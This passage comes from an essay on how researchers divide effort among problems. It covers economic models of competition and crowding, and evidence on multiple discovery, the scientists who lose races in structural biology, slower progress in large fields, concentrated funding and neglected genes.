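With a steady supply of new problems, whose values are spread roughly as in an earlier study of patents, they calculate that competition yields only about 28% of the value that the best allocation would. If switching between problems becomes very easy, this falls to about 17%, because people crowd more heavily into the best problems and their total effort on switching doesn't fall. The community ends up no better off than if every problem it solved were only as valuable as the worst one anybody works on.

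These figures are rough estimates from a model in which everyone knows what each problem is worth and can move to any other equally easily. In reality, a chemist can switch to a different molecule more easily than she can retrain as a historian. I would trust the direction of the result much more than its size.

The result also disappears if people lose nothing by switching problems and don't duplicate one another's work. Hopenhayn and Squintani concede that everyone should then work on the most valuable problem, solve it and go on to the next. In the race from earlier, a problem needs 50 person-years of work on average. Suppose ten people face two such problems, worth 3 and 2 units a year once solved. If they all start on the more valuable one, they solve it after five years on average and the other after ten. If they split evenly, they also solve one problem after five years and both after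 ten, but half the time they solve the less valuable one first. Splitting up therefore loses them 2.5 units on average. But if each person who changed problems needed a year to learn the new one, splitting up would save five people that year.

They attribute the crowding to nobody owning an unsolved problem. An owner would hire researchers only until the next one added less than she cost. Patents don't help, because they give rights only over the solution. Subsidies for less rewarding work might help, as they have with drugs for rare diseases. But prizes and academic careers may encourage too many people to chase the same few breakthroughs.

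### Easy projects and future technologies

In *The Direction of Innovation* (2017), Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus found a different fault. In their model, switching projects is free and nobody duplicates anyone's work, but firms still race towards easy projects. Suppose two firms can develop either an easy product worth 12 or a hard one worth 15, and whichever product is finished first makes the other worthless. A firm working alone takes an average of one year to develop the easy product and two years to develop the hard one.

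If both firms work on the hard product, each can expect 7.5. But if one switches to the easy product, it works twice as fast as its rival, so it wins two times out of three and can expect 8. The rival is then better off switching too, because it can expect 6 from the easy product and only 5 from the hard one. Both end up on the easy product. They finish six months sooner than they would have with the hard one, but their product is worth 12 instead of 15.

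Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, argues that competing researchers also put too little work into technologies that few people want to buy yet. He gives the example of cars, where nearly all research for decades went into improving petrol vehicles, although many people expected a large future market for alternatives. An inventor who improves petrol engines can sell the improvement at once, but one who improves electric cars has to wait for customers. By then, somebody else will probably have used her work to build something better, without paying her.

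In his simple version, a scientist divides her time between a technology people use now and one that may replace it in the next period. Suppose there is an even chance that it does, and a 90% chance that others will have improved on any invention by then, with each improvement making it 20% better. Suppose her chance of success in each technology rises with the square root of the time she gives it. She will then spend about 0.2% of her time on the future technology. The best share for society is about 12%, because society benefits from her invention even when somebody else gets the money from the improved version.

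Academic scientists may suffer less from this than firms do, since later authors at least cite the work they build on. Acemoglu also thinks that differences between researchers are a partial remedy. Some will work on the future technology because they are better at it, expect it to arrive sooner or find it more interesting than the profitable alternative. Kitcher similarly suggests that perseverance and personal loyalties can keep a few people on an unpopular approach.

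### Who enters the race

The models so far mostly divide a fixed number of people among problems. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, ask who will interrupt their ordinary work to join a race at all. They give each scientist a score, h, for her ability and resources together. If the scores of everyone in the race add up to H, a scientist with score h can expect

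$$V\frac{h}{H}-hx\frac{d}{H}-F.$$

V is the prize, and h/H is her chance of winning it. The problem's difficulty is d, so the race lasts d/H on average. While it lasts, she gives up ordinary work worth hx per unit of time. F is the cost of getting started, such as learning a technique or equipping a laboratory.

In their example, three specialists in ancient languages could try to decode some newly found symbols. Alice, a renowned scholar, has a score of 10, Bob, who is in mid-career, has 5, and Carol, who is just starting out, has 4. The prize is 20, the difficulty 5, the cost of giving up ordinary work 1, and the cost of getting started 4. These values give each person who tries an expected payoff of 15h/H − 4. Anyone who stays out gets zero.

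| Who enters | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 6 | 1 | – |
| Alice and Carol | 6.7 | – | 0.3 |
| Bob and Carol | – | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| All three | 3.9 | −0.05 | −0.8 |

There are two equilibria, meaning situations in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Either Alice and Bob enter, or Alice and Carol do. If Bob and Carol entered without Alice, she would join them, and then Bob or Carol would do better to leave.

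Bergstrom and colleagues expect Alice and Bob to enter, because Bob has more reason to enter than Carol when neither knows what the other will do. If Bob enters by mistake when Alice and Carol are already in, he loses 0.05, while Carol loses 0.8 by the same mistake. If he stays out by mistake, he loses 1, while Carol loses only 0.3. In general, their model predicts that the strongest scientists enter a race and the rest stay out. For a young researcher, the strength of the likely entrants therefore matters more than their number.

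Whether the right number of scientists enter depends on how much society values the answer compared with the scientists' prize. If the unit of time is a year, Bob shortens the expected wait from six months to four, and Carol would shorten it by about another three and a half weeks. If society bears the same start-up cost of 4 for each of them, Bob's entry is worthwhile when the answer is worth at least 24 units a year to society, and Carol's when it is worth at least 57. Too many scientists therefore enter when the answer is worth less than 24, since Bob enters anyway, and too few when it is worth more than 57, since Carol stays out.

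When the combined strength of the researchers already in a race doubles, a new entrant's chance of winning falls by about half, but the time she saves in reaching the result falls by about three quarters. The race therefore keeps attracting scientists long after another entrant has stopped adding much. However, competition does not always overcrowd a famous problem, because even a crowded race may need more people if the answer would save many lives and the scientific prize is modest.

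Bergstrom and colleagues then ask whether scientists should publish partial results. Daniela and Elton, with scores of 10 and 6, want to know how a bacterium moved from songbirds to poultry, so they have to find the mutation responsible and then work out how it acts. The first step carries a large prize and costs little to start, while the second carries a smaller prize and costs 6 to start.

If they publish the mutation as soon as one of them finds it, Elton drops out, because he could expect to lose about 0.4 by competing with Daniela on the rest. If they can publish only the complete answer, he keeps working to the end. Under these assumptions, the answer takes about 2.3 years on average when he stays, compared with 2.4 when they publish the mutation early and he drops out. They would finish fastest, in just under 1.9 years, if they published the mutation early and Elton stayed anyway.

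They then calculate that society does better without sharing, by 55.28 units to 51.03. I don't think their assumptions support this. Without sharing, the answer arrives only about six weeks sooner, and Elton's extra work and start-up costs outweigh that gain unless society values the answer roughly nine times as highly as they assume. Their example shows that openness can slow a solution by driving people out, but not that secrecy was the better policy in this case.

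### If everyone avoids the crowd

An individual can do better than these self-interested researchers by choosing for marginal value instead of credit. But others may be reasoning in the same way. With forty people on the cancer question and four on tuberculosis, the first thirteen newcomers each add more in tuberculosis, and the fourteenth should choose cancer. If a hundred new researchers all read the same table and chose tuberculosis, the last would add less than 0.01 units, when she could have added 0.64 in cancer.

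People who arrive one at a time and can see what the others have chosen don't have this problem. If thirty newcomers have to choose at the same moment without talking to each other, they could each choose at random. It would be best for about 21 of them to work on tuberculosis and nine on cancer, so each could choose tuberculosis with a probability of about 70%.

Drawing lots ignores the differences between people. If one of two researchers should leave a crowded problem, it matters which one goes. Suppose that two problems are again worth 3 and 2, and that the researchers have these chances of solving them:

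| | Problem worth 3 | Problem worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher | 60% | 50% |
| Junior researcher | 50% | 20% |

The senior researcher is better at both problems. If she takes the more valuable problem and her junior colleague takes the other, they produce 2.2 units on average, less than the 2.4 they would produce by both working on the more valuable one. But if she takes the less valuable problem and he takes the more valuable one, they produce 2.5. The junior researcher has what economists call a comparative advantage in the more valuable problem, because he is only slightly worse than she is at that one.

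So a researcher who is good at unpopular work should be quicker to leave a crowd than one who can do only what the crowd does. Bergstrom and colleagues leave this out of their model by assuming that someone with twice Bob's score is twice as good as he is at both her ordinary work and the big problem. But Alice might be the only person who can do her ordinary work, and Carol might decode symbols nearly as well as Alice.

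Researchers can also announce their plans. If Carol announced that she was entering the race and had already paid the start-up cost, Bob would do better to stay out, and neither would waste effort finding out what the other intended. Without Bob, the race would take about nine days longer. Announcements help most when people want to work on different problems but don't know who will choose which.

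Announcements don't help when people would rather compete. In the example with problems worth 3 and 2, a researcher who hears that her colleague has chosen the problem worth 3 will still join him if she wants credit. An announcement can even attract rivals to a good problem that nobody else had noticed. Hopenhayn and Squintani mention that firms may keep such opportunities secret, which makes it harder for a newcomer to count the people working on them. Announcements are also unreliable if researchers can make them freely, since someone could claim a problem just to keep others away.

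A funder or head of department can do more, because they can plan several people's work together. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, points out that changing methods takes scientists a lot of effort, and so argues that planning should concentrate on training and hiring. A department that wants more model-builders would do better to hire one than to persuade a crystallographer to retrain.

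### Darwin, Wallace and the Shapley value

When two people make the same discovery, it is hard to say how much each contributed. Dynomight recounts that Charles Darwin had kept his theory of natural selection unpublished for about twenty years when a letter from Alfred Russel Wallace startled him in June 1858 by proposing essentially the same theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two men together brought the theory forward by 30 years. Without Wallace's letter, Darwin would have delayed, and the gain would have been only 25 years. Without Darwin, Wallace would have been less persuasive, and the gain would have been worth 28 years.

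Counterfactual credit, which is based on each person's counterfactual impact, gives Darwin 2 years and Wallace 5. A person's Shapley value is the average of what they would have added on joining, taken over every order in which people could have joined.

| Years added | Darwin | Wallace |
|---|---|---|
| If Darwin joins first | 25 | 5 |
| If Wallace joins first | 2 | 28 |
| Shapley value | 13.5 | 16.5 |
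| Counterfactual credit | 2 | 5 |

Counterfactual credit is what each person adds when he joins last. As with the two proofs of Parisi's conjecture, the credits don't add up to the total. They come to 7 years, although the two men together saved 30. The men could also choose badly if they relied on these credits. Suppose each had another project as valuable as having natural selection 10 years sooner. Each could reason that the other would publish anyway, and both could leave. The world would then gain the equivalent of 20 years from their other projects and lose 30.

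The Shapley values add up to 30, so they are a fairer way to share praise. But they can be a worse guide to what to work on. Both men's Shapley values are above 10, so both would stay and together produce 30 units. If Darwin had gone back to geology and left natural selection to Wallace, they would have produced 38.

Similarly, when the two researchers choose between problems worth 3 and 2, each adds 1.5 to the richer problem if she joins first and 0.75 if she joins last. Her Shapley value is the average, 1.125, which is the same reward that led both of them to crowd onto that problem. When everyone is equally able, people who pursue an equal share of the credit are already choosing by Shapley value, so choosing by Shapley value leads to the same losses from crowding as sharing credit equally.

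Darwin and Wallace chose badly when they went by counterfactual credit only because each assumed that the other would stay. If Darwin decides first and tells Wallace that he is leaving, Wallace stays, because he would now add 28 instead of 5. If Wallace leaves first, Darwin stays, and they produce 35. Either way, they do better than if both had stayed. A researcher should therefore choose a problem by what she would add, but she needs to know what the others plan to do and to tell them if she changes her own plans.

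## What studies of science show about duplication and crowded fields

If credit draws as many people to the same problems as Hopenhayn and Squintani's model predicts, scientists should often find that somebody else has just published the result they were working on. Sociologists and economists have tried to measure how often this happens, what harm it does, and whether research slows down as more people join a field. Some of their studies cover crowding around a single result, and others cover crowding across a whole field. These can differ a great deal, because a field with thousands of people may still contain results that nobody is working on.

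### How often two people find the same thing

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiple discoveries, cases in which two or more people found the same thing independently. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that the sociologist Robert Merton later collected 264 cases, and that Dean Simonton collected 1,434 after a decade of searching. Merton concluded that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many discoveries unpublished when he died, and other people made them again. Merton thought that the results found by only one person were the ones that needed explaining.

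In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), patent law professor Mark Lemley similarly argues that almost every significant invention came from separate teams working independently at nearly the same time. Eight people have some claim to the steamboat, and Elisha Gray filed for a telephone patent on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell. Lemley also cites evidence that 90% to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against people who came up with the invention themselves rather than copying it.

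IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) argues that Lemley has the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt and others. Even if every story were right, the evidence would be weak because the cases aren't a random sample. A list of 1,434 multiples doesn't show how many other discoveries had only one discoverer, and famous inventions may attract more rivals than ordinary ones. The lawsuits are also a selected sample, since they show that the people patent owners sue have seldom copied, but most patents never lead to a lawsuit.

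Finding the rate of duplication requires starting with all the discoveries in an area and counting those with more than one discoverer. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to do this. The best data come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses a database that holds nearly every such structure, including some that never appeared in a journal.

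| What the researchers counted | Share with an independent rival |
|---|---|
| Scientists' current projects, from a survey in 1966 | about 2.5% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | up to 5.6% |
| Protein structure projects, 1999–2017 | 5% |
| United States patents, from disputes decided in 1998–2014 | about 0.02% |

Warren Hagstrom's survey covered 1,947 academics. Only 1.2% said they had already been beaten to the result of their current project, but if they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about twice that. 63% said they had been beaten to a result at least once in their career. The two figures are compatible, since a scientist who runs a 2.5% risk on each of forty projects has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

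The figure for evolutionary medicine is probably too high, because it counts new terms that appeared in more than one paper in the same year, and the same scientist may sometimes have written both papers. The patent figure is probably too low. It compares 1,329 formal disputes over who invented something first with 6.3 million patents, but an applicant who finds that a rival got there first may give up without a dispute. In most fields, there is no record of researchers who abandon a project for this reason.

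All four figures are averages, and important results have more rivals. In an early version of Hill and Stein's study, papers on proteins that two teams had solved independently received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. The most popular group of similar proteins in their data has almost fifty times as many entries as the typical group. Hagstrom also found that scientists who were cited more often were more likely to have lost a race.

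Two recent studies searched millions of papers by computer for simultaneous discoveries, and in both it was hard to tell whether two papers contained the same discovery. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) identifies 18,417 papers that may be part of a simultaneous discovery. The researchers read 80 of the most cited ones and judged that 64 were. But in 30 of those 64, the same authors had spread their findings over several papers, so only 34 of the 80 had an independent co-discoverer.

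Li and colleagues used the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. They treated a paper with a high index as having displaced its most cited reference. They took 12,564 highly cited papers with a high index, and when several had displaced the same reference, they counted those papers as multiple discoveries. They concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples, as Merton thought.

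This method finds some real multiples, such as Alan Turing's and Alonzo Church's work on what a machine can compute. But two papers can displace the same reference without making the same discovery. Li and colleagues argue that disruptive papers address the same problem as the work they displace, since the two share a field label 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance. However, the labels are as broad as "molecular biology", so two papers that share one may address quite different problems.

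Li and colleagues also found that more discoveries had a large number of discoverers than would be expected by chance if every discovery attracted about the same amount of effort. This was true in all four of the collections they examined, including Merton's and Simonton's. It suggests that crowding varies a lot from one result to another, so an average rate of 2% or 5% is a poor guide for someone choosing a particular problem.

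### Why a list of multiples can't show how long a result would have taken

Even a complete list of multiple discoveries wouldn't show how long the world would usually have waited for a discovery without its discoverer, because a discovery gets onto the list only if a second person was close behind the first. For a listed discovery, such as Scheele's discovery of oxygen, the gap between the two dates limits how much time the first person saved. But the list leaves out every discovery for which the next person would have needed another thirty years, so it is a poor guide to the usual delay.

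Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also points out that historians usually know who made a discovery, but not how many people tried. Suppose a hundred people are working on a problem, each with a 2% chance of solving it. On average two succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 87%. A funder who saw two solutions might decide that one was a waste and pay for only ten people next time. The chance of a solution would then fall to 18%.

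Merton thought that complaints about "wasteful duplication" were often mistaken. He accepted them for routine problems, which any competent person who works on them seriously will solve. For harder problems, he wanted to know how many people could work on one before adding more would barely raise the chance of success, but he admitted that he had not worked out how to calculate this. He also thought a second discovery of the same result could be useful, because scientists often overlook the first.

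Clancy roughly estimates how long a discovery would be delayed if a researcher dropped the project that would have led to it. Suppose the project takes a year, and there is a 2% to 3% chance that somebody else publishes the result in that time. If that chance stays the same every year, the result may not appear for a long time.

| Chance each year that somebody else publishes it | 2% | 3% | 10% |
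|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody has after 20 years | 67% | 54% | 12% |
| Average wait | 50 years | 33 years | 10 years |

If the project takes two years instead of one, the same overall risk of losing the race means a lower risk each year, and the first two figures for 20 years rise to 82% and 74%. The 10% column is Clancy's guess for an important result.

Some results are much more likely to be found than others, which makes the typical one even less likely to have a successor. Suppose that a tenth of results have a 20% chance of being found each year and the rest have a 0.5% chance. The average is still about 2.5%, but 82% of the results would remain unfound after twenty years, compared with about 61% if they all had the average chance. Nearly all the unfound results would be among the less popular nine-tenths.

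However, the chance could rise over time as other discoveries supply background knowledge, or fall as people lose interest in the subject. People usually stop looking for a result once it is published, so Clancy looks at patents, where an inventor may not know of an earlier application. He estimates that at most about 8% of patented inventions are reinvented over the next decade, but he hesitates to rely much on this estimate.

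Wars are a better test, because they can stop news of a discovery from reaching people who might make the same discovery. During the First World War, scientists' citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides. Before the war, a typical paper resembled papers from future enemy countries about as closely as it resembled papers from its own country. During the war, the two sides' papers grew less alike each year.

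Something similar happened in mathematics during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When he was able to ask a Soviet mathematician, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems. But neither case shows how often one side failed to make the other's discoveries, because titles show only what people were working on and Diaconis's story is a single example.

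Bostrom and Wentworth's view that a discoverer usually makes a result arrive only slightly sooner therefore seems about right for results whose importance everyone can see. For a result picked at random, the evidence suggests the opposite, and if the person working on it drops it, it may go undone for decades. Clancy thinks the discoveries most at risk of being missed are those that turn out to be important but didn't look it beforehand, because few people were trying to make them. A researcher who can recognise one of these has a much better chance of making a difference than one who joins many others on a famous problem.

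### What the loser of a race loses

Hill and Stein could study races because of how structural biologists publish. Journals require a team to deposit its structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public database, before a paper appears. The structure stays hidden until its release, usually two to six months later. If a second team deposits the same or a very similar structure during that time, neither team can have copied the other, and both have nearly finished. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in their data.

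In one of them, a team at Leiden University began collecting data on an enzyme complex seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but the Irvine team deposited its structure a week earlier. The Irvine structure came out in June 2013 and the Leiden one in August. The Irvine team published in *Science*, while the Leiden paper appeared in a less prominent journal. Over the next five years, other scientists cited the Irvine paper 52 times and the Leiden paper 39 times.

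If the Californians had worked on something else, biologists would have had the structure about two months later. In most of the other races, the winner probably saved no more than about six months, because the losing team had already deposited its structure and would have released it within that time. These are the clearest measurements available of how little time a winner can save, but they cover only close finishes. The other 95% of projects may have saved much more.

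Losers of these races do better than most scientists think. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect.

| | What biologists expect | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first, after one submits a paper | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing anyway | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

A paper that loses the race to publish gets 21% fewer citations than the winner, which is still 44% of the pair's total. Most of the gap arises because losers publish in less prominent journals, and among papers in the same journal the gap is only 4%. The effect on later careers is also moderate. Losing scientists' future work receives 20% fewer citations, with a drop of 34% for novices and 16% for veterans. Reputation also affects how the citations are split. A well-known laboratory that beats an obscure one gets 65% of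 them, while an obscure laboratory that beats a well-known one gets only 46%.

If the runner-up gets 44%, joining a crowded problem is less risky than in Kitcher's and Strevens's winner-takes-all models, and the pursuit of credit should do less to spread scientists across problems. But scientists choose based on what they expect, and the biologists in the survey expected the loser to get about 29%. Overestimating the penalty may keep some of them out of races worth entering despite the risk of losing.

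Teams that learn they have lost earlier in a project have more chance to adapt. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that had collected data but not deposited a structure when a rival released one. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost after depositing. Many used the time to solve additional structures or to study what the protein does, so they ended up with a somewhat different paper. Someone who only counted the people in a race would treat all of this work as duplication.

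Structural biology is also unusual in having one right answer to each question. Two economists who study the minimum wage may use different data and methods, so the second paper to appear can still teach readers something. Losing a race may therefore do less harm in economics than in structural biology. It may do more harm in pure mathematics, because mathematicians value a second proof less than experimenters value a repeated experiment.

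### What racing does to the work

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether the fear of losing makes scientists careless. They estimated how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before starting, such as the number of existing papers on the protein. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of estimated citations with those at the 10th.

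The promising structures were 4 percentage points (about 60%) more likely to end in a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster but less carefully, with quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality here means how precise the experimental data are and how well the published model fits them.

Hill and Stein tested whether the link between promise and poor quality arises because promising proteins are harder to work with. They tried to adjust for difficulty, and the link changed little. They also looked at government-funded groups whose job is to solve a wide variety of structures, and who care less about publishing first. If difficulty explained the link, it should be about as strong among these groups, but it was weaker. In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein asked researchers in several fields about imaginary projects. Those who believed that a project was very competitive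 planned to work faster and make fewer checks.

Later teams usually repair a poor structure by solving it again, which generally takes a whole new experiment and costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that racing has led biologists to spend between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such repairs since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if the cost per structure is treated as less certain. The narrower range corresponds to 19,000 to 55,000 repeated experiments.

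Races may have benefits that these figures leave out. Lemley thinks the fear of losing to a competitor can speed up invention, though he admits the history of major inventions only partly supports this. Independent teams also check one another. *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018) compares 2,493 published claims with the results of later large-scale experiments. The claims that held up best were those reported by several teams with no social ties to one another. The number of people working on a result therefore doesn't show how much it has been checked.

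This evidence fits well with Hopenhayn and Squintani's prediction that rewarding problems attract more rivals, but it is harder to say whether they attract too many. When two teams finish within months of each other, the second does little to bring the result sooner but does confirm the answer. Even a biologist who chooses a promising protein is more likely than not to finish without a close rival.

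### Whether large fields progress more slowly

A field can be crowded even if no two people in it are working on the same thing. Readers have limited time, so a new idea may get lost among thousands of others. Chu and Evans (2021) tested this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, using 90 million papers and the 1.8 billion citations among them, across 241 subjects. For each subject, they compared years when few papers were published with years when many were.

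When a subject was large, a greater share of new citations went to papers that were already famous. The list of most cited papers changed less from year to year. New papers were less likely to ever join it, and they scored lower on the disruption index. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on work they already know, and that when many new ideas appear at once, none gets enough attention to catch on.

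Chu and Evans make a stronger claim than Cotton-Barratt's law of logarithmic returns, under which extra people always add something. If Chu and Evans are right, adding people might reduce the number of new ideas that a field takes up.

But citations measure attention, and researchers can learn a lot without replacing their field's most famous papers. Those who cite a classic out of habit, or because it describes a method that everyone uses, may still be following new work. Fields also tend to grow over time, so other changes in publishing over the same period could explain part of the pattern.

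The disruption index has a further problem, which Li and colleagues' analysis of it makes clear. They show that a paper's index is approximately

$$D\approx\frac{d}{1+2.5\,C_{\max}/C}.$$

Here d depends on whether the people who cite the paper also cite its references. C is the paper's citation count, and C<sub>max</sub> is the citation count of its most cited reference. Suppose d is 0.5 and the paper has 1,000 citations. If its most cited reference has 500, the index is 0.22, which puts the paper in the top 2%. If that reference has 5,000, the index is only 0.04, although the paper has the same d and the same number of citations.

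In a large field, the most famous papers collect a huge number of citations, so new papers that build on them will tend to have a low index even if they are as original as papers in a small field. Li and colleagues say that the index measures how far a paper displaces its most cited reference and not, as many people believe, how innovative the paper is. Chu and Evans's other findings don't depend on the index, but they too are about which papers become famous.

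Chu and Evans's study gives some reason to avoid large fields, especially for a person who needs others to notice and use her work. It does not show that any particular result in a large field has enough people working on it. If researchers in large fields neglect new ideas, as Chu and Evans think, some of the best opportunities in those fields may have few people working on them.

### How duplication grows with the amount of research

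Economists have estimated duplication for a whole economy, but their estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. In *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth*, Gabrovski (2018) assumes that firms choose among equally good ideas without knowing what other firms have chosen, so some ideas attract several firms and others attract none. If several firms complete the same idea, one gets the patent and the others' work is wasted.

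If firms choose ideas at random, with an average of θ firms per idea, a share e<sup>−θ</sup> of ideas will attract no firms. This is also the chance that one more firm will pick an idea no other firm is pursuing. Gabrovski fits the model to data on the economy and finds that 39% of innovation is wasteful duplication, which corresponds to about 1.1 firms per idea.

| Firms per idea | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
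|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that is duplication | 21% | 39% | 52% |
| Share of ideas that nobody pursues | 61% | 34% | 18% |

The right-hand column, which has more duplication than the middle one, is roughly what Gabrovski thinks would be best for society if nobody could tell firms which ideas to choose. When firms choose blindly, the only way to leave fewer ideas untouched is to have more firms choosing, and some of them will inevitably choose the same idea. A high rate of duplication therefore does not by itself show that there is too much research. If someone could assign each firm a different idea, no duplication would be needed.

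The 39% comes from the model and is far above the 5% of projects that Hill and Stein found in late races. Gabrovski's figure could still be closer to the truth for firms, which keep their plans secret and may abandon a project long before anyone could detect a race. But he assumes that every firm succeeds and that all ideas are equally attractive, while real firms often fail and have some idea of what their rivals are working on.

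The 2017 version of Gabrovski's *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth* provides some direct evidence for the mechanism. In American patent data from 1976 to 2006, each firm had a lower chance of getting a patent when there were more firms per idea. Competition for a limited number of ideas would produce this pattern, but so could patent examiners who became stricter as applications piled up.

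### Concentrating money on a few researchers

Funders also face a kind of crowding when they keep giving grants to the same people. In *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) compared the grants that each of 12,720 researchers in Québec received between 1998 and 2012 with the papers each published from 2000 to 2013. In health and the social sciences, about a fifth of the researchers had four-fifths of the money.

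They fitted a curve in which output is proportional to funding raised to some power. Their figures are easier to compare when converted into the percentage increase in output that goes with twice as much funding. An increase of less than 100% means diminishing returns.

| Extra output with twice the funding | All researchers | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Health, all articles | 19% | 32% |
| Health, highly cited articles | 18% | 56% |
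| Natural sciences and engineering, all articles | 25% | 90% |
| Natural sciences and engineering, highly cited articles | 18% | 133% |
| Social sciences, all articles | 14% | 56% |
| Social sciences, highly cited articles | 6% | 30% |

Returns diminish in every row except highly cited work in the natural sciences and engineering. There, returns increase once Mongeon and colleagues remove the outliers, researchers with unusually low output for their funding or unusually high output for very little funding. The outliers were only 60 of 3,142 researchers, so a few people have a large influence on the result. The pattern of diminishing returns is strongest in health, where it is clear with or without the outliers.

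The comparison doesn't show what would happen if a funder gave a particular researcher more money. Funders try to choose people who will publish a lot, which would make money look more productive than it is, and this strengthens the case for diminishing returns. But some researchers get large grants because they need expensive equipment, and giving the money to somebody else wouldn't make that work cheaper.

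If the 32% figure for health is causal, splitting one large grant between two equally able researchers would produce about 50% more articles. But researchers may differ greatly in ability. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or less administrative work. The typical professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding. Professors who expect to do more with the money should be willing to give up more, so the answers indicate how productive they think they are.

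Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that, within a narrow field, professors near the top are about 29 times as productive as those near the bottom. They calculate that moving money and time to the people who could use them best would raise scientific output by about 160%. They regard these figures as plausible upper limits. The questions were hypothetical, and professors may misjudge their own productivity or be productive only because of advantages they built up earlier.

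The two studies are compatible, because returns can diminish for each researcher while some researchers still produce much more per dollar than others. Neither study measures how many people are working on the same result, and a laboratory's funding doesn't show this, since a rich laboratory may be the only one working on its problem while a hundred poor ones race for the same result. Mongeon and colleagues' findings favour spreading money among people, but those people could all be working on one popular topic. The differences in productivity still matter to someone choosing where to work, because being much better suited to a crowded field than to an empty one could outweigh a tenfold difference in the number of people.

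### Whether scientists cluster too much

Researchers can't directly observe whether scientists have chosen the best mix of topics, so they compare scientists' actual choices with some alternative. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, treated biomedical chemistry as a network in which a discovery links two molecules. They used millions of papers and patents spanning thirty years to work out how scientists choose which link to study next, then simulated thousands of other ways of choosing.

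Scientists mostly added links around molecules that were already well known, and they became more cautious over time. In simulations, this strategy worked well when little of the network was known and poorly later. Scientists would have uncovered a mature network much faster by taking more risks, or by publishing failed experiments so that others didn't repeat them. Caution still suits individual scientists because it gives them a steady supply of publishable results.

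The goal in the simulations is to discover links, but scientists may be right to care more about links to important molecules. A well-known protein is often well known because it causes disease. Even so, the change over time is hard to explain as good judgement, because scientists ought to move further away from a famous molecule as they use up the easy discoveries around it.

*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in human genetics. Biologists concentrate on about 2,000 of roughly 20,000 genes. Stoeger and colleagues could use a small number of a gene's chemical, physical and biological properties to predict how much attention it had received. Many of these properties had made the gene easy to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s. Some of the neglected genes have strong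 links to disease.

Decades ago, biologists often had a good reason to avoid certain genes, because they lacked the tools to study them. Many now have the tools but still study the familiar genes, so the objection that an empty field is probably empty for a good reason is weaker here. Careers may be part of the explanation, since young scientists who worked on the least studied genes were about half as likely to go on to run their own laboratory. Stoeger and colleagues can't show that the choice of gene caused this, but a student who knew the figure would have a reason to choose a popular gene.

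Artificial intelligence may be strengthening scientists' tendency to crowd into popular topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But papers that used AI covered a roughly 5% narrower range of topics and were associated with 22% less engagement between scientists. One likely reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where data are already plentiful, and popular topics tend to have more data.

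Scientists who took up AI early may already have been more productive, so the tools may not explain all of the difference in output. A 5% narrowing is also small, and most of the papers predate AI systems that can do research by themselves. If such systems make it easier to collect data on unfamiliar subjects, the narrowing could reverse.

These studies support the view that scientists left to themselves crowd onto familiar topics, which is a reason to look for good problems elsewhere. They also suggest that funders can reduce this crowding. The government-funded groups that Hill and Stein used for comparison solve structures that other biologists have left alone, partly to make later structures easier to solve. Only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's, so a biologist who needed publications to keep her job would have little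 reason to do the same work.

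## How to judge whether a project is already well covered

A researcher who leaves a popular topic still has to check that nobody else is about to get the result she wants. Coverage is how far existing and expected work will deliver a specific result without her. Nobody publishes figures for it, so she has to estimate it. Medicine is the best field to learn this from, because medical researchers have studied their own overlapping work closely, and patients can suffer when nobody notices the overlap.

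### When the answer already exists

A result is fully covered if somebody has already found it. This can be hard to notice in medicine, because ten small trials of a drug may each be inconclusive and still settle the question together. A meta-analysis combines the results of similar trials. In a cumulative meta-analysis, researchers add the trials one at a time, in order, and update the combined result after each, which shows when the answer became clear.

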